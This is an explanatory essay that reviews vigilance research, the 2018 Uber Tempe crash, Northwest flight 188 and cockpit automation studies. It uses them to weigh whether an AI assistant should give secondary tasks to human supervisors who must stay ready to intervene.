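# Should an AI assistant fill a supervisor's idle time when that person must stay ready to intervene?

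## Why staying ready to intervene is hard

In supervisory control, a machine runs a process while a person watches over it, ready to step in when the machine fails or signals that it needs help. Drivers of automated cars do this for part of a journey, and airline pilots, drone operators and power-station control room staff do it for much of their working lives. Most of the job is idle time, when the automation needs no action from the supervisor but the supervisor must still be ready to intervene.

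An operator in a chemical plant's control room has not had to intervene for an hour, because the temperatures are steady and the valves open and close automatically. An AI assistant on her console offers her something to do. It might suggest going through last month's maintenance paperwork, put on a film, or chat with her. It might instead ask which of the three reactors has drifted furthest from its set temperature since noon, a question she can answer only by checking them.

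These offers would occupy the operator in different ways. Unrelated work or entertainment draws her eyes and mind away from the plant, often for minutes at a time. Conversation leaves her eyes free but takes up some of her thinking. A question about the process directs both her eyes and her mind back to the plant. Researchers call all of these "secondary tasks", a term for anything a supervisor does besides the supervised task. Which offers help and which harm depends on why people fail at monitoring, and psychologists have disagreed about that for more than 75 years.

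### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, looking for blips from German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but they missed more blips as a patrol went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

Mackworth built a simplified imitation of the radar screen, called the clock test. *Vigilance*, See's 2014 review for Sandia National Laboratories, describes a black pointer that moved 0.3 inches around a blank dial every second. Occasionally it jumped 0.6 inches instead, and the participant had to press a key. The test lasted two hours. Accuracy dropped by about 10 percent in the first half-hour and then fell more slowly, according to the National Academies chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*. Psychologists call this fall in detection, or the slowing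 of responses that often comes with it, the vigilance decrement. In later experiments with many kinds of task, the decline was typically complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

Mackworth also looked for remedies. Urging people to be especially attentive did nothing. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) recounts that feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decrement, as did a half-hour break or a telephone call in the middle of the watch. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (Robison, Flores and Rudd, 2026) also found that feedback helps, though the benefit depends partly on the watcher's cognitive ability. The telephone call is more relevant here because it suggests that an interruption can help a watcher without giving her a long rest, though what the caller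 said may have mattered as much as the break in the monotony.

It is unclear how far these findings carry over to a control room. In a typical laboratory vigil, 2 to 5 percent of events are signals, but real signals can be far rarer. Sentries commonly stand six-hour watches for weeks without detecting anything significant, according to See. People seem to miss a larger share of signals when signals are rare. *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* compared frequent targets (16 per block) with rare ones (two per block). With frequent targets, people improved over the first blocks and settled at missing about 17 percent. With rare targets, their misses climbed to 76 percent in the last block, though any single figure is shaky with only two targets per block.

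The psychologist Peter Hancock argues that the vigilance decrement is largely an artefact of forcing people to sit through a vigil in a laboratory. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, reply that similar declines occur in automated driving and military surveillance. They also acknowledge that a study of mammogram reading, where a miss can be fatal, found no loss of sensitivity over time. The laboratory results are therefore a reason to worry about supervisors, but a poor estimate of how much any particular supervisor will miss.

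### What a falling hit rate can mean

The hit rate, the share of critical events that the supervisor detects, is the obvious thing to measure, but it does not capture something important.

Suppose the plant operator's screens show 100 real faults and 100 harmless flickers an hour, an unrealistically high number that keeps the arithmetic easy. In the first hour she reports 84 of the faults and 16 of the flickers, so her hit rate is 84 percent and her false-alarm rate is 16 percent. Some hours later her hit rate has dropped to 69 percent, but that figure alone doesn't show why. If she now reports only 7 of the flickers, she has become more reluctant to report anything. If she reports 31 of them, she has become worse at telling a fault from a flicker.

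Signal detection theory separates them. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, give the basic picture: every event supplies the watcher with some amount of evidence, real signals supply more on average than noise does, and the watcher says "signal" whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages. The response criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold. If z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, and both kinds of event vary equally, then

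d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

In the first hour, the operator's sensitivity (d′) is about 2 and response bias (c) is 0. In the reluctant case, d′ stays at about 2 while c rises to about 0.5. In the other case, c stays at 0 and d′ halves to about 1.

The studies that Klein and Feltmate review repeatedly find that watchers shift to a stricter criterion. Researchers have disagreed for much longer about whether sensitivity also falls, partly because the two changes are hard to separate statistically. Most people in vigilance experiments give almost no false alarms, and a rate that starts near zero can hardly fall. A watcher who only becomes more cautious therefore produces fewer hits and an almost unchanged false-alarm rate, which looks like a loss of sensitivity.

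In 1963 the researchers Harry Jerison and Ronald Pickett raised a third possibility, that the watcher may have stopped attending to the display altogether. During such a lapse she makes no hits and no false alarms, whatever her sensitivity or criterion. In recent analyses that Hemmerich and colleagues cite, these lapses and the stricter criterion contribute most reliably to the decrement. An assistant that puts on a film for a supervisor is more or less arranging for such a lapse to happen.

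### Too much work, or too little

*Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, 2008), the classic statement of the overload account, argues that watching a screen is hard work even when the screen is quiet. On this view, the watcher must repeatedly judge whether what she sees is a signal. Each judgement draws on a limited supply of attention, which has no chance to recover during an unbroken watch. An added task would draw on the same supply, so it should worsen the decline in her performance over the watch.

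The rival underload account attributes the decrement to boredom. When too little happens, arousal falls and attention drifts from the task. In a well-known version by the psychologists Ian Robertson and Tom Manly, repetition makes the watcher "mindless", so she continues the routine without effortful attention. This account predicts the opposite effect from an added task, since a moderately engaging one should keep her alert and shrink the decrement.

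Grier, Warm and colleagues, in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* (2003), tested whether vigilance declines because people become mindless or because sustained attention takes effort. Robertson and Manly had designed a task to encourage mindlessness, in which people press a key for every ordinary event and hold back for the rare signal. Grier and colleagues gave this task to 32 students and the conventional version, pressing only for signals, to 32 others. Both groups inspected images of "parts" on a screen for 50 minutes, at 20 a minute, with 5 percent of them faulty. If Robertson and Manly's version caused mindlessness, the students doing it should have found it less demanding and less stressful than the other group found theirs, but they did not. Both groups rated their workload near the top of the scale, far above people who had sorted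 playing cards, and both worried more about their performance as time went on.

This is decent evidence against the idea that watchers simply stop paying attention. It is weaker evidence that they run out of a mental resource, because engagement with the task also fell in both groups, as an underload theorist would expect, and a high effort rating need not mean a high load. *Models of sustained attention* (Esterman and Rothlein, 2019) describes an opportunity-cost model, in which a task feels more effortful when the alternatives are more attractive. Someone watching a dull screen could then honestly report working hard because she would much rather be doing something else.

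Other results are mixed on whether attention is a supply that simply drains. Esterman and Rothlein point out that easier tasks sometimes produce steeper declines in performance, and that the promise of a reward eliminated the decline in one of their own experiments. Both results are hard to explain if attention simply drains. *Vigilance decrement and mind-wandering in sustained attention tasks* reports a result that fits the idea better. Accuracy fell from 59 to 50 percent over four blocks when demands were high, and stayed around 65 percent when they were low.

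These findings may be compatible if people watch best under moderate load. Hemmerich and colleagues describe an experiment in which performance declined under low and high load but held steady in between, though they add that this pattern does not always replicate. If the pattern is right, the two accounts need not conflict in every case, and the effect of an added task depends on how loaded the supervisor already is. Short questions to drivers of partially automated cars test this more directly.

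Paula Desmond and Peter Hancock distinguished active fatigue, which comes from constantly adjusting controls, from passive fatigue, which comes from monitoring a system that rarely or never needs adjusting. Passive fatigue can leave even a well-rested person tired and disengaged. In *Active and Passive Fatigue in Simulated Driving* (2013), Saxby, Matthews and colleagues induced it by letting a simulated car drive itself. Participants' engagement dropped further than it did in people who drove normally or steered against gusts of wind. The researchers suggest that lightening the workload may relieve only active fatigue. This is probably the best argument for offering an idle supervisor something to do.

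### Daydreams and fading goals

Two further accounts do not choose between overload and underload. The first, *A Resource-Control Account of Sustained Attention* (Thomson, Besner and Smilek, 2015), proposes that the total amount of attention stays constant over a watch. In this account, the mind wanders by default, and keeping it on the task takes executive control. That control weakens with time, so daydreams gradually take up the attention that watching needs.

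Tests of the theory have mostly involved watching with no second task, but it seems to imply that some of the supervisor's attention will leave the screens anyway. If so, a light task that replaces a daydream might draw no additional attention away, while a task more absorbing than a daydream would draw away more than the daydream did. Hemmerich and colleagues point out that the theory does not explain very concretely why control should weaken and has not been tested extensively.

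The second account is goal habituation. Ariga and Lleras (2011), in *Brief and rare mental "breaks" keep you focused*, suggest that the goal itself loses force when it stays active without a break, and that dropping it for a moment lets the person take it up afresh. They asked people to do a visual vigilance task while remembering some digits. Performance showed the usual steep decline in people who recalled the digits only at the end, but no decline in those who had to recall them now and then during the task. On this account, an added task helps because it gives a break from the main goal, so it should be brief and rare, and its content should hardly matter.

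Helton and Russell, who favour the overload account, replied in *Rest is best* (2015) with a test in which the content of the interruption did matter. In the larger of two experiments, 521 students watched a screen for small ovals in the wrong position. They watched for about three and a half minutes, were interrupted for less than two minutes, and then resumed watching. The table gives the change in average response time from just before to just after the interruption.

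| What people did during the interruption | Change in response time |
|---|---|
| Rested, with a countdown | 12 ms faster |
| Remembered letters | 4 ms slower (not significant) |
| Remembered positions of dots | 18 ms slower |
| Watched for a rare letter | 25 ms slower |
| Carried on watching the ovals | 41 ms slower |

Helton and Russell had predicted roughly this order from the amount of processing each activity shares with watching for ovals. Doing nothing beat all three substitute tasks, and the three differed from one another, though they should have done about equally well if only a switch of goal mattered. The differences are tiny in absolute terms and the watches were very short, so it would be rash to treat the differences as safety margins. Still, the order suggests that words interfere less than spatial material with a job that consists of looking.

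Neither experiment quite matches the plant operator's situation. In Helton and Russell's study, no oval could appear during the breaks, so the students could look away without missing anything, which the operator cannot count on. Ariga and Lleras's study comes closer because participants fitted the digits into an ongoing watch, but recalling a few digits is a much smaller task than answering an email. In the editorial *Advances in vigilance research*, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) conclude that no single framework accounts for the decrement, so an assistant cannot rely on one theory to conclude that filling the time is safe.

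### Ready for what?

So far the supervisor's job has been to notice something, but a driver must also be ready to take control of the car. How much of the noticing falls to the driver depends on the level of automation. The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, of which Levels 2 and 3 matter most here. At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times. At Level 3, conditional automation, the car drives itself in set conditions. The driver may look away but must respond to a takeover request, which is a signal to resume control within a stated or implied time.

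A Level 2 driver has to catch silent failures, in which the car drifts towards a barrier or fails to brake for a stopped lorry without any warning. Like Mackworth's observers, she has to keep watching for a signal, but missing one can kill her. A Level 3 system is supposed to detect the problem and issue a takeover request, so a decline in the driver's watching matters less. She needs to be reachable when the request comes, and then to work out quickly what is going on. If the Level 3 system fails silently, there may be nobody watching the road.

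Experiments on takeovers usually report a takeover time, which runs from the request or critical event to the person's first effective control action. This time is easy to record but also easy to over-interpret, because a faster takeover is not necessarily a safer one. A driver who is reading when the takeover request sounds might drop the book, grab the wheel and brake hard within a couple of seconds, without having seen the van close behind her. Another driver might take a second longer because she checks the mirror and then moves into a free lane.

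Takeover readiness therefore requires noticing the need to intervene, understanding the situation and acting well in the time available, as well as speed. Researchers call this understanding situation awareness, which means perceiving what is around, grasping what it means and anticipating what comes next. A secondary task can damage one of these abilities and spare another. Watching a film at Level 2 mainly threatens the driver's ability to notice that she needs to intervene. At Level 3, the chime may well draw her attention away from the film but leave her holding the wheel with no idea of the traffic around her.

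What a study finds can depend on what it measures. In a second simulator experiment by Saxby and colleagues, students took the wheel back after a stretch of automated driving. About two and a half minutes later, a parked van pulled out in front of them. They braked and steered later than students who had been driving all along, and were more likely to crash. But their lane-keeping was no worse, so a study that measured only lane-keeping would have found no harm from the automated driving.

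## The 2018 Tempe crash: a test-car operator with little to do

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over if the car made a mistake. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes.

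The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents without assigning legal blame, had the car's logs and video from a camera pointed at Vasquez. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash to fractions of a second. Uber was aiming for Level 4, at which a car needs no human backup within a set area. But the system was unfinished, so Vasquez had to watch the road at all times, as a Level 2 driver does. Company rules also required her to keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake.

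### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator's eyes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Move down to the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Down |
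| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Down |
| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Return to the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | On the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as Vasquez turns the wheel | On the road |

The system tracked Herzberg for more than five seconds without detecting that she was crossing the road. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, including the evidence that she was moving sideways. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

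Uber had added the one-second delay because it was worried about false alarms. The delay applied whenever avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g), or braking that came on too abruptly. During that second, the system checked whether the hazard was real and the operator was supposed to act, but the car made no sound to alert her when the delay began. If hard braking could still prevent the collision after the delay, the car would brake. If not, it would sound an alert and slow gradually rather than brake hard to soften the impact.

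For Vasquez this was in effect a silent failure, because the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg when the alert sounded. She turned the wheel 0.18 seconds later, almost certainly because she had seen Herzberg, having looked up about a second before impact. The 0.18 seconds would be an extremely fast takeover time if she had been responding to the alert. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Automatic braking could have prevented the crash without depending on anyone's attention. The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, but Uber disabled it while Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. When Volvo simulated the crash with its system on, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so these results probably overstate the system's performance slightly.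 With that system off and Uber's own braking suppressed, the operator was the only protection left.

According to the board, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it in time. The street lighting was adequate. In a night-time check at the site, a police officer driving the same car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet before the point of impact. However, the officer was driving at 5 mph and presumably knew someone would be there.

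The board concluded that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. That seems right, but staying attentive is harder than it sounds, since Mackworth's observers soon began to miss signals. A person in the road is much easier to see than those signals were, so an operator who had kept watching the road would probably still have seen her, though perhaps a little late.

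### Where the operator was looking

The car spent almost 39 minutes on public roads before the crash and was moving for 31.5 of them. Vasquez spent 34 percent of that moving time, or nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. In roughly the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, about once every eight seconds. Seven of those looks lasted at least three seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9 seconds.

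The operator last looked down 6 seconds before impact and kept looking down for 5 seconds, while the car travelled about 320 feet. This was not unusual for her that evening. On the previous loop, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road without incident. She was dividing her time between the road and something else, and she was looking down for nearly all of the time in which she could have seen the danger ahead.

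The camera did not show what was at the bottom of the console. Investigators inferred it from the operator's phone records, which showed that her account was streaming a television show from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m. The crash happened at 9:58. The board concluded that she was "visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone".

The stream started about three minutes before the car reached a public road. It looks more as though Vasquez expected an uneventful drive and arranged entertainment in advance than as though she tried to concentrate, got bored and gradually drifted away. She had good reason to expect an uneventful drive, because she had driven the loop more than 70 times in autonomous mode.

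### The task that Uber had assigned

Uber had also given her a task. A tablet in the middle of the dashboard showed the route and let her "tag" three kinds of event: something notable outside, such as a stopped school bus; odd behaviour by the car; and a fault in the equipment inside it. Operators were supposed to tag an event as soon as they safely could. While the car was moving, the tablet allowed only tags that took one or two touches.

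The assigned task of tagging is more like the question about drifting reactor temperatures than like a film, because an operator has to be watching the road and the car to have anything to tag. Entering the tag takes her eyes off the road, but only briefly.

Until the autumn of 2017, a second person did this work. One person sat in the driver's seat and watched the road, while an "event tagger" sat in the passenger seat with a laptop. According to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), the driver called out cyclists, pedestrians and stop signs, and the tagger confirmed whether the system had detected them. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman’s Factual Report* differs slightly, describing the co-pilot as the one who called out road signs and helped to navigate. In both accounts, much of the conversation was about the road.

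Uber then introduced the tablet, combined the two jobs and removed the second person. It told investigators that the change let it put more test cars on the road and that the tablet had made tagging simple enough for one operator. Vasquez had started her training as a tagger and switched to working alone on 25 October 2017, less than five months before the crash.

The operator last used the tablet about 19 minutes before the crash. The system had sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and she took control within three seconds. She tagged the event and switched the automation back on ten seconds later. The tablet displayed nothing that needed a response for the rest of the trip.

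The crash is therefore evidence of how a person can fill empty time without being prompted, but not evidence that an assigned task caused a death. The tagging task had produced no activity for 19 minutes, and the board attributed the operator's distraction to her personal phone, which Uber's rules forbade her to use.

According to the streaming records, the show was already playing when the earlier handover alert sounded, and she still responded in three seconds. Nobody knows how well she understood the traffic at that moment, and the situation was probably much easier. But she could evidently respond to an alert that came in time, and the one on Mill Avenue came 0.2 seconds before impact.

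### What the second operator had provided

The board found that removing the second operator took away a person who might have spotted the hazard or reminded the driver of her duties, and also gave the remaining operator more to do, including looking away from the road to use the tablet. The operator does have more to do when there is something to tag, but during the last 19 minutes of this trip the combined job involved almost no activity beyond watching.

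Operators told Wired that they had to get used to spending hours alone on repetitive loops and found it harder to resist their phones. Adam Caplinger, an operator in Pittsburgh, took a photo at a red light on his first day alone and reported himself. When managers showed him the video, he saw that he had kept typing after the car started moving, which he did not remember. "My eyes did go to my phone a lot more than I realized," he said. Flavio Beltran, who had designed the poster at the Tempe garage warning operators not to pick up their phones, lost his job for photographing a plane's contrail.

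Both men said they would not have taken the pictures with a colleague in the car. Uber had fired them both, so they had some reason to blame its policy. The cars were also getting better at driving. One Pittsburgh worker recalled the "wild bronco" days, when the cars' frequent and dramatic mistakes made it easier to stay focused. Operators lost a companion and much of their work at around the same time, and interviews are not enough to separate the two effects.

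If the companion did help, one reason may be that a colleague would have seen the phone. Another may be that the calling-out routine gave the driver a steady reason to look at the road and say what was there. An AI assistant could imitate that routine fairly easily, but it would not necessarily exert the same social pressure. Nobody measured how much each part contributed in Uber's cars.

### Complacency and oversight

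The board described the long looks at the phone as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less carefully because it rarely fails. The operator therefore becomes more likely to miss a failure as the system improves. Vasquez had needed to take over once, for a few seconds, in 39 minutes. The board said of monitoring automation in general that "humans are very poor at this task".

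Complacency differs from the vigilance decrement because a complacent operator may be able to watch but see little reason to. The board ruled out fatigue as a factor, but its account covers the operator's opportunities to sleep in the days before the crash, and it did not test for passive fatigue. One trip is not enough to determine how much complacency, boredom and deliberate rule-breaking each contributed.

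Uber could have discovered the problem earlier. It had a camera facing every operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Still, between April 2017 and February 2018 the company caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, retrained nine and fired nine. Those figures cover months both before and after the change to single operators, so they don't show whether phone use rose afterwards. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed video of Vasquez, who received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

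Uber had at least one direct warning. According to Wired, Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers five days before the crash and urged them to put a second operator back in every car.

The board named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all of which it traced to a poor safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

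Its six recommendations were mostly about making someone check a company's plans:

- The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of vehicle safety, should require safety self-assessments from companies testing automated cars, and evaluate them, including whether the companies monitor operators' engagement adequately.
- Arizona should require an application that includes a plan for inattentive operators, and have experts review it before granting a permit.
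- The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators should encourage other states to do the same.
- Uber should finish setting up a formal safety management system.

None of the six proposes giving operators more to do. Uber's own changes gave the driver less to do. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in the car to do the tagging, so the driver only had to watch and take over when needed. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also limited drivers to four hours behind the wheel per shift, with a break after two.

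These are sensible precautions, but there is no way to tell from Uber's later testing which of them worked. The company had also cut the cars' top speed from 45 to 25 mph, confined them to a one-mile loop, turned Volvo's emergency braking back on and removed the one-second delay.

### The criminal case

In March 2019, the county attorney handling the case found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber (Fortune, 2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. On 28 July 2023 (Newsday, 2023), she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

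Her explanation had changed by then. She had told NTSB investigators she was looking at the tablet just before the crash, but its log recorded no input from her. According to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, her lawyers later said she was reading a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee. They said the television show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat and, according to Gizmodo, that she was only listening to it.

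If the lawyers were right, Vasquez was looking at work of a kind that an employer's AI assistant might plausibly offer during a quiet stretch. That work would still have been outside the tagging task, and Uber's policy banned using a hand-held phone while driving. Vasquez pleaded guilty, so no trial tested the two accounts.

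## Airline cockpits and control rooms: other activities on watch

After the Tempe crash, Uber put a second person back in its test cars. Airliners carry two pilots partly for the same reason, so that each can catch what the other misses. On 21 October 2009, both pilots of Northwest Airlines flight 188 lost track of their flight and flew past their destination.

### Northwest flight 188

An Airbus A320 was flying 144 passengers from San Diego to Minneapolis at 37,000 feet, on a route the crew had programmed into its computer. At 6:56 p.m. central time, a controller in Denver told the pilots to change radio frequency, and the first officer read the new frequency back correctly. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, he probably began to dial it in but never completed the change. The crew did not transmit again until 8:12 p.m. They were out of contact with the controllers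 responsible for them for about 1 hour and 17 minutes.

That first mistake, which probably had nothing to do with laptops, seems to have happened around dinner, when the captain had left for the lavatory and a flight attendant was in the cockpit, as security procedures required. The interruption may have distracted the first officer, and no second pilot was there to notice that he had not checked in with the next controller.

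After dinner, the pilots started talking about the system for bidding on the next month's flights, which had changed when Northwest merged with Delta. The captain had got a schedule he did not want and took out his laptop to show the first officer. Four or five minutes into the conversation, the first officer opened his own laptop and began teaching the captain how the system worked.

Meanwhile, the airline's dispatchers sent the pilots eight text messages. Each arrival made a notice blink on a cockpit screen, but without a sound. As the aircraft neared Minneapolis, other displays showed at least nine messages about its position, because nobody had entered the landing data. The pilots noticed none of this until a flight attendant called to ask when they would arrive. By then they were over Eau Claire, Wisconsin. The captain later estimated that the pilots' conversation had lasted about 15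 minutes.

The laptops could have blocked the main flight displays, depending on where the pilots put them, but probably not the screen where the dispatchers' messages were blinking. The NTSB concluded that the conversation and the computers together had reduced the pilots' monitoring and awareness of time. Both men also heard chatter over the cockpit speakers, which may have made everything seem normal.

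The radio was quiet partly because something had already gone wrong. An assistant could easily have judged the pilots free for another task, since they had no calls to answer and no turns to make. An assistant that starts a task whenever a supervisor seems idle needs a way to check that the supervisor really is free, for instance by confirming that the crew has contacted the current controller.

The controllers were slow to notice as well. Flight 188 passed through two Denver sectors before anyone realised that the crew had not checked in, almost 30 minutes after their last transmission. Airliners dropped out of radio contact several times in some shifts, usually briefly. The NTSB thought this had probably made the controllers complacent.

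### The ban on personal devices

Northwest already prohibited portable electronic devices in the cockpit. Several incidents, including this one and a case in which a pilot sent a text message while taxiing, prompted Congress to make personal use of such devices in the cockpit illegal in 2012. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wrote the ban into its rules for scheduled airlines two years later and explained its reasoning in the Federal Register (2014).

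A 1981 rule already barred non-essential activities during critical phases of flight. The new rule prohibits pilots at their duty stations from using phones, tablets, e-readers, laptops and similar devices for personal purposes from the start of taxiing until the aircraft parks. The ban applies whether the pilot or the airline owns the device. Pilots may use a device for work directly related to operating the aircraft, or for emergency, safety-related or employment-related communications, but only under FAA-approved procedures.

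The schedules on flight 188 were arguably related to employment, but the FAA said the rule would still have prohibited using laptops to discuss them, because the discussion was not part of an approved procedure. The FAA's *Prohibition on Personal Use of Electronic Devices on the Flight Deck* (2014), a notice to airlines, lists bidding for schedules, texting and reading among the banned activities, even on devices in airplane mode. The same ban would apply to a general-purpose AI assistant that offered to sort out a pilot's roster during a quiet stretch, unless the airline had an approved procedure for it.

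Many pilots objected that the ban could make flying less safe. They said that crews had for decades stayed mentally active on long flights with newspapers, books and crosswords, and that e-readers and tablets were just replacing printed material. They warned that pilots with nothing to do could become bored and inattentive. The Air Line Pilots Association, their union, also opposed the rule.

The FAA agreed that mental engagement at cruising altitude helps keep pilots alert, but argued that some activities damage situation awareness more than others. It cited research showing that realistic three-dimensional displays can become an "attention sink". That research was about displays used for flying, so it is rather indirect evidence about an e-reader showing a page of text.

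The device ban is slightly odd in scope, because it stops a pilot in cruise from reading a novel on an e-reader but not on paper. It would not have stopped the conversation on flight 188 either. One commenter suggested letting one pilot use a device while the other did not, which might have preserved some of the benefit pilots described. The FAA replied that Congress had applied the ban to both pilots at all times.

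### When monitoring is the only job

Comparing people who only watch with people who also have other jobs shows more directly how other work affects monitoring. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a computer simulation for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the instruments for faults, and they had to catch any fault it missed.

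The system caught the same share of faults throughout for some participants, while for others its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the consistent system were much worse at detecting its failures than people whose system varied. But when participants only had to monitor, they detected failures very efficiently, and consistency made no difference.

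*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) reports a similar experiment with 24 adults and describes the method in more detail. Four gauges showed temperatures and pressures, and 16 faults occurred in every ten-minute block. A highly reliable version of the automation caught 14 of them and an unreliable version caught nine. A red light came on when the automation caught a fault, but a green "OK" light stayed on when it missed one, and the participant then had ten seconds to notice the gauge and press a key.

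After the fourth block, the group with varying reliability detected more than 80 percent of the faults that the automation missed. Detection in the group with constant reliability stayed low, and it made no difference whether the system caught 14 faults or nine. The results fit the researchers' prediction that people would settle early into a fixed view of an unchanging system and then stop questioning it. When the automation stopped working completely for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but did not catch up with the other.

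These experiments show that complacency can develop in under half an hour, even though the participants knew that the automation was imperfect. They also give some support to keeping supervisors free of other work, but the other work in them was demanding. Steering required continual corrections with a joystick, and in the 1992 experiment the researchers told participants to focus on steering and fuel. An occasional question from an assistant would draw much less attention away from the gauges. The faults were also far more frequent than an airline crew would meet, which probably made it easier to sustain monitoring when it was the only task.

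### What pilots do in a quiet cockpit

Airline pilots' work already consisted largely of monitoring. In 1972, the crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet became absorbed in a burned-out landing-gear light and did not notice that the aircraft was descending into the Florida Everglades. Airlines responded by making one pilot responsible for flying and the other for monitoring, with duties such as calling out altitudes.

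In *Vigilance impossible*, Casner and Schooler (2015) studied 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, as they monitored flights in a full-motion simulator. The pilots had to call out as the aircraft approached each assigned altitude. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked whether they were thinking about the flight or something else, and noted whether they were doing anything besides monitoring.

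The pilots missed 25 percent of the callouts, and only one of the 16 made all nine. The flights averaged 16.5 minutes, and performance did not decline over that time, perhaps because other duties kept interrupting the watch. Whether pilots missed a callout depended much more on what they were doing when it came due than on how long they had been flying. The table also shows what they reported thinking about when the experimenter next asked.

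| What the pilot was doing or thinking | Callouts made |
|---|---|
| Only monitoring when the callout was due | 93 of 113 (82%) |
| Talking or using equipment when the callout was due | 11 of 26 (42%) |
| Next reported thinking about the flight | 69 of 81 (85%) |
| Next reported thinking about something else | 27 of 35 (77%) |

The interruptions were a normal part of the job, such as answering air traffic control or operating the aircraft's systems, but they were associated with a much larger drop in performance than daydreaming was. The comparison is rough, because the categories overlap and a pilot's thoughts can change within two minutes. Busy moments may also have been harder for other reasons. Even so, the comparison is a reason not to judge a secondary task by whether it keeps the mind from wandering.

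Pilots reported off-task thoughts at 10 percent of the checks when they were talking or using equipment, and at 43 percent when they were not. These activities kept their minds on the flight but also seem to have drawn their attention away from the altitude. An assistant that discusses the flight with a pilot could cause the same distraction, even if the conversation is relevant.

Daydreaming did some harm, though. During arrivals, when one altitude callout followed another, pilots made 91 percent of callouts before reporting thoughts about the flight and 68 percent before reporting other thoughts. During approaches, which had more breaks between callouts, they made 70 percent before reporting thoughts about the flight and 92 percent before reporting other thoughts. The researchers attribute this reversal to pilots often saving their daydreams for the breaks. In the approaches, 32 of the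 38 reports of wandering thoughts came when no callout was pending. Some of these percentages are based on only a dozen or two callouts, so they are imprecise.

A pilot's role also seemed to affect attention. At the highest level of automation, both pilots mostly watched the aircraft and spent fairly similar amounts of time on other activities. Yet participants reported off-task thoughts at 41 percent of checks when they were the monitoring pilot and at 21 percent when they were officially the one flying. Feeling responsible for the aircraft may keep a person's attention on it even when there is little to do. Casual entertainment from an assistant could weaken that feeling, but this experiment did not test that.

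*Thoughts in Flight*, an earlier study by the same researchers (Casner and Schooler, 2014), examined how automation affects pilots' thoughts. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Are commercial airliners too automated?*, pilots using more automation did not report more off-task thoughts overall, and they thought more about the "big picture" of the flight. Their minds wandered more when the flight was going smoothly and the automation required no action from them. Freeing pilots from routine work can therefore help them think about the flight, at least when something about it needs thought.

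Control rooms have the same quiet stretches. In 1987, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been inattentive on duty, and some had been sleeping. The case shows how badly a watch can break down, but it is weak evidence for giving operators extra tasks. Sleep loss and poor management, which extra tasks would not fix, can also leave a control room unwatched.

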